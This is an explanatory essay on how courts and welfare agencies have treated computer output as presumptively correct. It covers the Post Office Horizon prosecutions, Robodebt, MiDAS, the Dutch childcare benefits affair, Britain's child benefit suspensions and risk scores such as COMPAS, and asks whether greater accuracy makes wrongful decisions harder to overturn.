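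In practice the test was easy to pass. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working, although she was not a computer expert. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought the section did little to catch the main causes of computer error, and it relied on the view that most errors are either immediately obvious or come from data entry mistakes.

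Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, effective the next year. Courts then fell back on an older presumption that mechanical instruments, such as speedometers and traffic lights, work properly. A broken traffic light usually looks broken, but an accounting program can handle a million transactions correctly and then lose money on one unusual sequence of keystrokes, with nothing on the screen to show it.

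### The Horizon prosecutions

At about the same time, the Post Office was installing a new accounting system, Horizon, in its branches. ICL, a company owned by Fujitsu, had built it. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, and its early versions were unreliable, so the case can't show how high accuracy affects people who dispute an error. But it is the best-documented example of what can happen to them when an institution insists its computer is right.

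Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have, and when the branch had less, the Post Office generally told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. The software had no option for disputing a shortfall. Many sub-postmasters who rang the helpline remember staff telling them that nobody else was having problems. This kept them from learning about problems at other branches, which would have been their best evidence.

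*Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (Dillon) reports more than 900 wrongful convictions. The Post Office brought about 700 of the cases, acting as investigator and prosecutor as well as supposed victim. The benefits department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, according to *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Flinders, 2026). A 2024 act of Parliament quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions but did not cover that department's cases.

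Lee Castleton took over a Post Office branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, in 2003. Within months Horizon was showing shortfalls, which grew to about £25,000. He rang the helplines 91 times. The Post Office suspended him and then sued him, and he represented himself because he couldn't afford a lawyer. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove them wrong. A Fujitsu engineer testified that she had found no sign of a fault. In January 2007 the judge ruled that Horizon had been "working properly in all material respects" and that the money was really missing. Castleton also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

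Castleton's case was civil, so section 69 would not have helped him even if Parliament had kept it. The criminal cases may not have depended on the presumption either. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case in which anyone quoted it against a sub-postmaster. Perhaps lawyers on both sides took it for granted. But the people involved may have just believed the computer, and repealing the presumption would not have changed that.

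### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

Fujitsu kept a log of known errors. Its staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2010 a newly discovered bug was corrupting the accounts of about 60 branches. According to the notes of a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, telling branches about it could affect court cases where people disputed Horizon's figures. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had argued that Horizon was at fault, but nobody told them about the bug. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters lacked the computing and forensic accounting skills to find the faults themselves.

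In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The people convicted in earlier cases did not learn of that advice until 2020.

The sub-postmasters won only after 555 of them sued as a group, with money from a litigation funder. Computer Weekly published its first report in May 2009, and the case was settled for £57.75 million in December 2019, according to the magazine's timeline published with Christie's *Government wrong to pass the buck on computer evidence reform*. Most of that money went to legal costs and the funder. The Post Office spent more than £100 million defending its position, according to Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters as an MP. He told the Lords in March 2026, in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, that the Post Office was now opposing the first appeal over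 Capture, a faulty system that some branches had used before Horizon.

### Three million accounts

At the trial of Horizon's reliability, the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, gave an unusually clear version of the argument that a complaint against a good system is probably wrong. He argued that any given set of branch accounts was very unlikely to contain a fault, because branches had produced about three million sets of monthly accounts since Horizon began and the known bugs had affected few of them. Even if another 100 bugs had gone unnoticed and each had corrupted 30 sets of accounts, 3,000 sets would be wrong, and the chance that any particular set was wrong would be only one in 1,000.

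Mr Justice Fraser gave the calculation no weight in the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019. He found that it rested on assumptions the evidence did not support, and he relied instead on records of what the software had done in particular branches. Most of the 29 alleged bugs he examined turned out to be real. He concluded that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that its replacement still had a significant number of bugs.

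The calculation would have been a poor guide even with better assumptions. Three thousand wrong accounts are more than enough to explain every claim in the lawsuit and every conviction. The disputed accounts also weren't a random sample of the three million, because they came from branches with large shortfalls that sub-postmasters swore they couldn't explain. If bugs and theft each caused such a shortfall in one account in 1,000, bugs would have caused half of these shortfalls. To blame the sub-postmaster, a court would need to know that theft was much more common than software error, and Worden's figure didn't measure theft.

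The list of known bugs also left out any bug that nobody had noticed and traced to the software. When a sub-postmaster covered a false shortfall from her savings, no error was recorded against Horizon.

Suppose Horizon had been 100 times better, corrupting 30 accounts instead of 3,000. Far fewer people would have suffered, so the stronger claim would fail. But those 30 people, scattered over two decades, would have had no group of 555 to join and probably no funder. Worden's argument would also have looked much more convincing. They might well never have cleared their names, so the weaker claim could still hold.

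### Was it only a failure of disclosure?

The Ministry of Justice has blamed the Post Office cases on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". On this view, the existing rules would have protected the sub-postmasters if the Post Office had followed them. Prosecutors must hand over material that might help the defense, and the error logs would have been enough to rebut the presumption.

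The Court of Appeal's April 2021 judgment, which quashed 39 convictions, partly supports this. The court found serious failures of investigation and disclosure, but it also found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as a proven loss, and had proceeded as if the accused had to prove that no loss had occurred. Christie, an IT consultant and former auditor, argues that the two problems can't be separated. A presumption that the defendant can rebut is fair only if the other side discloses what it knows and the defendant can afford to use it, and neither was true in the Horizon cases.

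Bringing back section 69 might not have helped much. For years after its repeal, Fujitsu staff continued to declare in signed witness statements, in nearly the old law's wording, that to the best of their knowledge the system had been operating properly. A court that accepted a store detective's word about a till would probably have accepted theirs. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) consider both section 69 and the presumption outdated.

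### Attempts at reform

The Ministry of Justice sought evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. In February 2026, four members of the House of Lords proposed restoring section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti, who introduced the amendment, said the presumption had reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases.

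Levitt replied that the amendment was too broad. Criminal courts see computer evidence every day, including text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency, and she feared that having to prove all of it reliable could bring them to a standstill. She could see "a very different case" for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence. Baroness Kidron, another sponsor, had heard the same argument from earlier ministers. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, she asks how evidence so pervasive can be allowed to "remain above the law".

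Levitt's worry is partly reasonable. If both sides agree that a text message is genuine, an expert report on the phone would waste time. Christie also thinks that requiring proof in every case would be impractical, and has proposed a two-stage test. Anyone offering computer evidence would first have to disclose the system's known errors and show that they had developed, managed and audited it responsibly. Only those who failed the first stage would have to prove that the evidence itself was reliable.

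In the Horizon cases, the first stage would have revealed the error log. It would do less for someone wronged by a well-run and highly accurate system, because the owner would pass and the presumption would still apply. Even so, she would get a list of ways the system had gone wrong before and could check whether any matched her case, which would help her much more than an average error rate.

In March 2026 the sponsors proposed a narrower amendment, the text of which is on Parallel Parliament. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The second condition might have made it harder to dispute the output of very accurate systems, since a judge could decide that an excellent record left no room for a reasonable challenge.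 But the amendment also called for court rules giving people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence.

Both main opposition parties in the Lords supported abolishing the presumption, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for over a decade, cited a letter in which Levitt said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said that criminal justice in those countries had "not ground to a halt". But he understood that Levitt wanted to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot also asked for matching changes in the civil courts, where Castleton had lost.

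The plan that followed is modest. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) for May 1 record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. According to the committee's agenda, the rules would encourage compliance with conditions that the law already imposes. One of the two provisions involved, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that information a person entered into a machine was accurate, but it expressly preserves the presumption that the machine was properly set. Better compliance might therefore catch a clerk's typing error, but the presumption would still cover a bug like Horizon's.

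The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly came into force in October. They did not change the part on hearsay, where the new rules would go, and the presumption remains the law.

### The American proposal

A proposed addition to the US Federal Rules of Evidence, Rule 707, would require a party that offers a computer's conclusion without an expert to show that it is probably reliable, instead of letting the court presume so. Rule 702 already sets this test for expert testimony, but a party may avoid it by offering the computer's conclusion without an expert. Stone explains in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* that the party would have to show that the output rested on sufficient facts or data, and that the system used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the facts. The draft exempts simple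 scientific instruments. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafters' example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to prove that a doctor had missed a disease.

The federal judiciary's evidence committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department against. The department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the draft addressed speculative future needs, according to *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026). The American Bar Association also called the draft redundant. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, objected that "machine-generated evidence", read literally, includes any computer printout. Levitt had similarly objected that the British amendment was too broad.

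Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That wording would distinguish a stored email from a program's conclusion that two faces match. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* also reports her response to critics who feared that the rule would let in AI evidence without a human expert. She wrote that "the status quo already allows this."

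In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned to gather more views at a small conference that fall. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

Rule 707 would have helped the sub-postmasters more than the English presumption did, because the Post Office would have had to show that Horizon was reliable before using its figures as evidence. The rule would help less if someone were wronged by a system that really is accurate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) discussed admitting the output of a system that nobody can explain if validation studies show a low error rate. Such studies are a good reason to let a jury hear the evidence, but they don't show whether a particular output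 is one of the rare errors. The draft's requirement that the system apply its methods reliably to the facts of the case comes closer to addressing this. If a judge treated a low average error rate as satisfying that requirement, the defendant would again have to find the fault herself.

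## Welfare debts and fraud findings made by computer

A welfare agency can act on its computer's findings without a court presuming that they are right. It can stop a payment or take a supposed debt out of someone's tax refund, and leave that person to dispute it afterwards. Agencies in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain did this to thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. All four systems are notorious failures, and none was accurate enough to be a direct test of whether accuracy makes errors harder to correct. But courts and inquiries recorded how people tried to dispute the results and what eventually worked.

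### Robodebt

Australian welfare benefits depend on income in each fortnight, which recipients report as they go. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government compared those reports with pay records from the tax office, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system divided a person's recorded pay evenly across the fortnights it covered. If that average was higher than the income she had reported while on benefits, the system treated her as having under-reported.

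Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A shop employs a student all year. For half the year she works full-time and claims no benefit. For the other half the shop has no shifts for her, so she correctly reports no income and receives the full benefit.

| | Real income per fortnight | Benefit received | Averaged income | Benefit due on the average | Supposed overpayment |
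|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights with work | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 | n/a | $0 |
| 13 fortnights without work | $0 | $500 | $1,000 | $50 | $450 |

The system would find an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights and demand $5,850 that she doesn't owe. Her reports, the shop's records and the arithmetic are all correct. The mistake is in assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight. The same method would have given the right answer for someone on a steady wage.

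Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who wrote an expert report on the scheme, points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide. He had warned about the method in 2017. He recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

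The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. Some of these people had been overpaid, but the government eventually cancelled every debt based on averaging without working out what each person owed, so nobody knows how many of the debts were false. About 202,000 other people in the class action got nothing from its first settlement, because officials had mostly based their final debts on payslips and bank statements.

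Recipients had to disprove the computer's figure. If someone did not reply with enough evidence, the system raised the debt, sometimes over pay from several years earlier. In a passage of its report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the royal commission wrote that compliance officers used to examine the file and use their legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, that work fell to the recipient, who also faced an automatic 10% penalty.

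Some people objected and won. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 decisions. The government kept using the method and did not appeal to a court that could have settled whether it was lawful, so each win corrected only one person's debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing important tribunal decisions on social security and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

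The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not concede that averaging was invalid until a test case in November 2019. Refunds began in July 2020. The class action first settled for $112 million in 2021. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and in June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the last individual claims should be paid by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

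### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It compared workers' claims with employers' records, and when the two differed, it could issue a fraud finding without anyone reading the file. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over a whole quarter, including weeks when the worker had no job.

Blake, citing the news site Proof News, reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years. The state reviewed 22,000 of the findings and found no fraud in 93% of them. It also reviewed findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong, so involving a person did not reliably prevent false accusations.

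A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' allegations as true at that stage of the case. The agency sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account he no longer checked because he had stopped claiming. If he didn't answer within ten days, the agency could find that he had committed fraud and demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Fraud normally requires intent, but the agency needed only a mismatch and no reply. Many workers learned of the finding only when the state seized their wages or tax refund, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

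Claimants and their lawyers sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. Michigan's highest court did not rule until 2022 that the claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

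The computer played a smaller part in the Netherlands. The tax office there paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model, trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications, to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had taken into account whether an applicant was a Dutch national, and that this was discriminatory. Amnesty International reported that the staff who examined the applications got no explanation of the scores.

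A high score meant only that someone should look at the file, so it could not be wrong in the way a false debt is. The inquiries did not establish how many of the families the model picked out were fully entitled to their money. The model did not cause the harm to some of the best-known victims. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they all used.

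A parent under suspicion had to document the care and her payments for it. If she couldn't show that she had paid her full share of the cost, the tax office could reclaim the whole year's benefit, even when only a few hundred euros were missing. Many families received demands for tens of thousands of euros. Parents who objected could wait years for an answer, and the tax office withheld relevant documents from the courts. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

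Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for several of the 300 families, noticed what they had in common, and the national ombudsman criticized their treatment in 2017. That year a lawyer inside the tax office advised compensating them, but the advice stayed secret until 2020. Two journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing for answers. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings in *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognized tens of thousands of parents as victims.

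### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who normally have to live in the United Kingdom. In 2025 it used Home Office travel records to look for parents who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the records included people who had booked a flight but never boarded it. They left out journeys by ferry, by train and across the land border with Ireland, so a family that flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin could seem to have emigrated.

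Sharna Vincent's family called off a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because of a serious illness, but she received a letter about it two years later, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days and flew both ways through Heathrow, but HMRC told him it had no record of his return, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

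HMRC opened 23,794 of these enquiries between August and October 2025 and suspended the family's payments at the start of each one. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told members of parliament in a letter that by July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases, and that the parents in 14,400 of them were eligible. About 61% of the suspensions were therefore wrong. In Northern Ireland, 90% were wrong.

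The true share could be higher or lower. In January 2026, HMRC had found 1,109 parents ineligible, just under 5%. Another 5,600 had not responded to its letters and calls, and it deemed them to have left the country, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). By the end of February the ineligible group had grown to 9,600. It then shrank to 9,300 as some parents got their decisions reversed. Others may have been eligible but never replied. But HMRC also let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had moved away.

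Parents had a month to prove that they lived in the country, using travel tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a medical summary. Those who had traveled to most European countries got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC often already had the evidence it needed. When it checked its own payroll tax records, it restored 5,327 payments automatically, more than a fifth of those it had suspended. In a 2024 pilot, staff had made that check before contacting anyone. HMRC stopped checking the records first because the temporary staff it was now using lacked the experience to do it.

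Correction was much faster than in the other cases. HMRC realized in mid-October that something was wrong, as phone calls increased and journalists and politicians took up families' cases. Its count of formal complaints about child benefit had not risen, so that count would not have revealed the problem. Within two to four weeks, HMRC had restored the payroll check, apologized and begun accepting confirmation by phone. By the end of December, it had settled 93% of the cases in which parents turned out to be eligible. It paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

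The pilot had also hurt eligible families. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 parents in 2024, and 1,411 of them, or 39%, were entitled to the money. The remaining 61% was still a higher success rate than the 50% in HMRC's other child benefit checks. The National Audit Office reports that this relatively high rate confirmed HMRC's rationale for suspending payments immediately. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to illustrating the argument about accuracy, because an agency treated a better record as a reason to give people less protection. But the record was far from excellent, and HMRC had already been suspending payments immediately in similar small exercises.

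The pilot is also a real example of a low overall rate of wrongful suspensions obscuring how often flags were wrong. HMRC wrongly suspended only 0.7% of the 200,000 claimants in its initial random sample, but two in five suspensions were mistakes.

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. It now gives parents at least a month to reply before it suspends payments, and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. Only about half of the parents in the first 650 closed cases were ineligible, so the flags are still poor, but a family is now much less likely to lose its income because of a wrong one.

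| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | British child benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer produced | Debts based on averaged pay | Fraud findings from mismatched records | Risk scores that chose files for staff | Matches suggesting long absences |
| How often it was wrong | Unknown, but averaging alone was never a lawful basis | 93% of 22,000 findings reviewed | Unknown | About 61% of suspensions |
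| Who had to prove what | Recipients, their pay in each fortnight | Workers, that they had not committed fraud | Parents, the care and their full payments | Parents, that they lived in the country |
| What happened to people who objected | About 29 tribunal decisions left the method in place | Many missed the deadline to appeal | Long delays, withheld files and unhelpful courts | Mostly restored within months |
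| How the fault surfaced | Tribunals, critics and a test case | Lawsuits and a state review | A lawyer, the ombudsman, the press and parliament | Phone calls, the press and politicians |
| Time until the practice stopped | Over four years | Nearly two years | More than five years after the 2014 suspensions | About three months |

### Newer checks in South Africa and the United States

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with no income. Since 2022, applicants have had to apply online, an automated system has checked their bank accounts and official databases, and in many cases the government has treated the result as final. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for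 someone else. As with Robodebt, the system could read the records correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that drop, because some of the people who lost the grant may not have qualified for it. In January 2025 the High Court ruled that the regulations authorizing these checks were unconstitutional. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for August 2026.

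In the United States, a federal law is pushing states to check food benefits more closely. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. Some states could owe billions of dollars a year, according to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*.

Blake reports that Michigan, which used MiDAS, now uses AI to look for mistakes before staff approve a case. The tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per case. Officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case that is correct. Nevada scores cases by risk so staff can check the most likely mistakes first, and West Virginia has bought the same software. All three states say staff still make the decisions, an important difference from MiDAS.

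The official error rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away, because a separate measure covers them. A state that demanded more paperwork could therefore improve its official accuracy while refusing more people who qualify. Someone who challenged a wrongful refusal would then face an agency with a better record, even though that record did not count mistakes like hers.

### Savings targets, harsh rules and official denial

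The inquiries mostly blamed causes other than misplaced faith in an accurate machine. The royal commission's findings on Robodebt, which the Federal Court of Australia quoted at length in 2026, are mainly about politics. The government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package that included the scheme. Government lawyers had raised concerns in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to ministers avoided the problem by omitting any mention of averaging and falsely stating that officials would calculate payments the same way as before.

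Recipients did have trouble being believed, but the commission again blamed a politician, Alan Tudge, the minister responsible in 2017. It found that he had used the media in a way that undermined the credibility of complaints about the scheme. His strategy could work whether or not the computer was accurate. In 2021, the judge who approved the first settlement still thought a "stuff-up" was a more likely explanation than a conspiracy. The documents that changed this understanding came out only because a later government set up a royal commission.

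The Dutch parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament, the tax office and the courts. Much of the damage came from a harsh rule, which a more accurate computer system would not have changed. If a parent really had paid 200 euros too little, a perfect system would have detected the shortfall, and the tax office would still have demanded repayment of the whole year's benefit.

In Britain, the auditors found that HMRC had put no single senior official in charge of the exercise and had not formally assessed the risk of dropping the payroll check. Its focus on catching fraud also led it to pay too little attention to the effect on families. The auditors found no harsh law or years of denial, and HMRC changed course within weeks of recognizing the problem. A larger share of MiDAS's findings were wrong, yet its victims waited far longer for correction, so officials' willingness to admit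 mistakes probably mattered more than how visible the mistakes were.

This rival explanation accounts for most of the harm in Australia and the Netherlands, and for much of the delay in Michigan. It accounts less well for the first weeks of the British case, when nobody was defending the results in public. HMRC knew that travel records alone could not establish where someone lived, but it suspended payments based on them because it had designed the process that way. An agency can therefore presume that a system is right even when its own staff know that the evidence is insufficient.

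### What scandals can and cannot prove

Most of these systems were inaccurate, some extremely so. They show that errors can go uncorrected for years when an agency acts on a computer's output first and then makes the person disprove it. They can't by themselves show that real accuracy also makes errors harder to correct. If anything, they weaken the case for blaming accuracy, because wrong decisions were very hard to undo even when the systems were inaccurate.

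Scandals are also poor evidence for or against the effect, since a system usually has to hurt many people before anyone holds an inquiry. If an accurate system wronged 20 people a year and none of them got a remedy, there would probably be no royal commission or class action. Most famous failures would therefore involve inaccurate systems whether or not the argument about accuracy was correct.

The three stages of the British exercise might have offered a better test, because the same agency looked for the same problem with flags of different quality. A researcher could have compared how long families waited at each stage to get wrongly suspended payments back. The comparison would have been rough, because procedures changed too. But HMRC couldn't give the auditors even an average time for restoring payments.

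### If the systems had been 99.9% accurate

The stronger claim would fail if 99.9% of the people each system accused had really owed the money, committed the fraud or left the country. About 430 of the 433,000 people in the Robodebt figures would then have faced a false debt. HMRC would have wrongly suspended payments to about 24 families instead of 14,400, and perhaps one of those families would have lived in Northern Ireland.

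The 24 families would still have lost their payments before anyone heard from them. They would have needed the same bank statements and school letters, and HMRC would still have assumed that a parent too ill to reply had emigrated. A Michigan worker who missed the questionnaire would still have faced a fourfold penalty. None of these rules depends on how often the computer is wrong, and a good accuracy record would make them easier to defend.

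The payroll check would have been harder to defend if only 24 suspensions had been wrong. At an assumed five minutes per case, checking all 23,794 would take about 2,000 hours. The real check restored 5,327 payments, which at that rate works out to about 22 minutes of staff time for each. With only 24 to restore, each would have taken more than 80 hours, even if the check caught them all. An official could reasonably conclude that the time was better spent elsewhere, though the check would still be worth making if a computer could do most of it.

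There would also have been no surge of calls to HMRC and no cluster of families in Northern Ireland for journalists to find. The few people wronged would have had little chance of bringing a group lawsuit, as with a much better Horizon. The Robodebt class action had about 648,000 members, yet the judge in 2021 doubted that outside funding would have been available and thought the case would probably not have gone ahead if the law firm had not taken on the financial risk.

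The remaining mistakes would probably have had less in common, too. Robodebt could not have reached 99.9% accuracy without replacing averages with actual fortnightly pay, and the errors left over might have come from a mistyped date or a stranger's payslip. When a tribunal rejected averaging, every other recipient could use the same argument, but a ruling that one payslip belonged to somebody else would have helped only the person who managed to prove it.

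## Risk scores, where there may be no error to point to

A claimant can disprove a false debt by showing that a payslip belongs to somebody else, but a person given a risk score has much less to disprove. The score is a number estimating how likely she is to do or be something, such as commit another crime or misreport income, and officials use it to decide how to treat her.

Suppose a court's software gives each of 100 defendants a 70% chance of reoffending, and 70 of them do. Statisticians call such a score calibrated, because it matches the share of people who reoffend. The other 30 did not reoffend, but none of them can show that the score was wrong, since a 70% chance means that about 30 in 100 won't reoffend. If a judge had kept all 100 in jail, nobody would know which 30 would not have reoffended.

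A fraud score is a little easier to test, because an investigator can find out whether a claimant misreported her income. But even if he clears her, officials can defend the score by saying they only called her a risk.

Calibration is a weak test of accuracy, though. If 40% of all defendants reoffend, software that scores everyone at 40% is perfectly calibrated but useless. A better model might split the 100 defendants who scored 70% into 60 with a 90% chance of reoffending and 40 with a 40% chance. It would also be calibrated, since 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 would reoffend, for the same total of 70. If judges jail everyone who scores above 50%, they jail 30 people who would not have reoffended under the old model and only six under the better one. The stronger claim fails here. But each of those six has to argue against a score of 90% instead of 70%, which makes the weaker claim plausible.

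### Data, model and decision

A person can dispute the data behind a risk score, the model that calculated it, or the decision based on it. *State v. Loomis* involved all three. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing, among other things, his high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016.

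The court thought Loomis had a fair chance to dispute the data, because he could check his questionnaire answers and his criminal record. He couldn't examine the model, because the company treated how it weighted each answer as a trade secret. The court allowed this but required a written warning to judges about the limits of the scores. It also ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. That didn't help Loomis, because the trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

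Also in 2016, the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 24% of white defendants. The company that developed COMPAS replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

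Both were correct, and researchers soon proved that the conflict is generally unavoidable when groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of the first group and 30% of the second reoffend. If a model flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend, it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend in the first group (40%) and 120 of the 700 in the second (17%). A man in the first group who doesn't reoffend can show that people like him are wrongly flagged more often, but he still can't show that anyone miscalculated his own score.

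### Investigations that confirm the score

An office that investigates only high scorers will find wrongdoing only among high scorers. In the invented example below, two districts each have 10,000 claimants, and 5% of the claims in each are incorrect. The office believes the northern district is riskier and makes 900 of its 1,000 checks there.

| District | Incorrect claims | Claims checked | Incorrect claims found | Incorrect claims missed |
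|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | 900 | 45 | 455 |
| South | 500 | 100 | 5 | 495 |

Anyone who counted only known cases would conclude that the north had nine times as many incorrect claims. A model that treated unchecked claims as correct would learn the same pattern. If it were used to assign investigators, even more would go north, and each new case they found would look like a success.

Comparing rates instead of totals would fix this example, since 5% of checks in each district found something. But rates are comparable only if the checked claims resemble the unchecked ones and the checks are equally thorough. If investigators search the homes of high scorers and only glance at the bank statements of low scorers, they will find more mistakes among the high scorers even if both groups are equally honest.

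From 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model trained on 12,707 past investigations to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients (PS News, 2023). According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, some referrals led only to document checks, while others led to home visits where investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Some people lost part or all of their benefits over small errors.

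Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED later obtained the model and its training data and rebuilt it. They found that it was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender, according to an account published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell called it essentially "random guessing" (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). The Rotterdam case is therefore poor evidence about accurate scores. It shows that a city can use a faulty score for years, but not whether records of past investigations helped to hide the faults.

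### Scores that people don't know about

People can't dispute a score they don't know exists. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from different public bodies to flag people for possible fraud investigations. The state would not reveal its risk indicators or how the model worked, and the law did not require it to tell people they had been flagged. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life because the system was too opaque for anyone to check properly. The people and groups who sued did not have to prove that any flag was wrong.

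Rotterdam paused its model in 2021 after auditors found that residents couldn't tell whether it had flagged them, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Feathers (2023) recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that reporters learned key facts about the model only because officials accidentally sent them the information.

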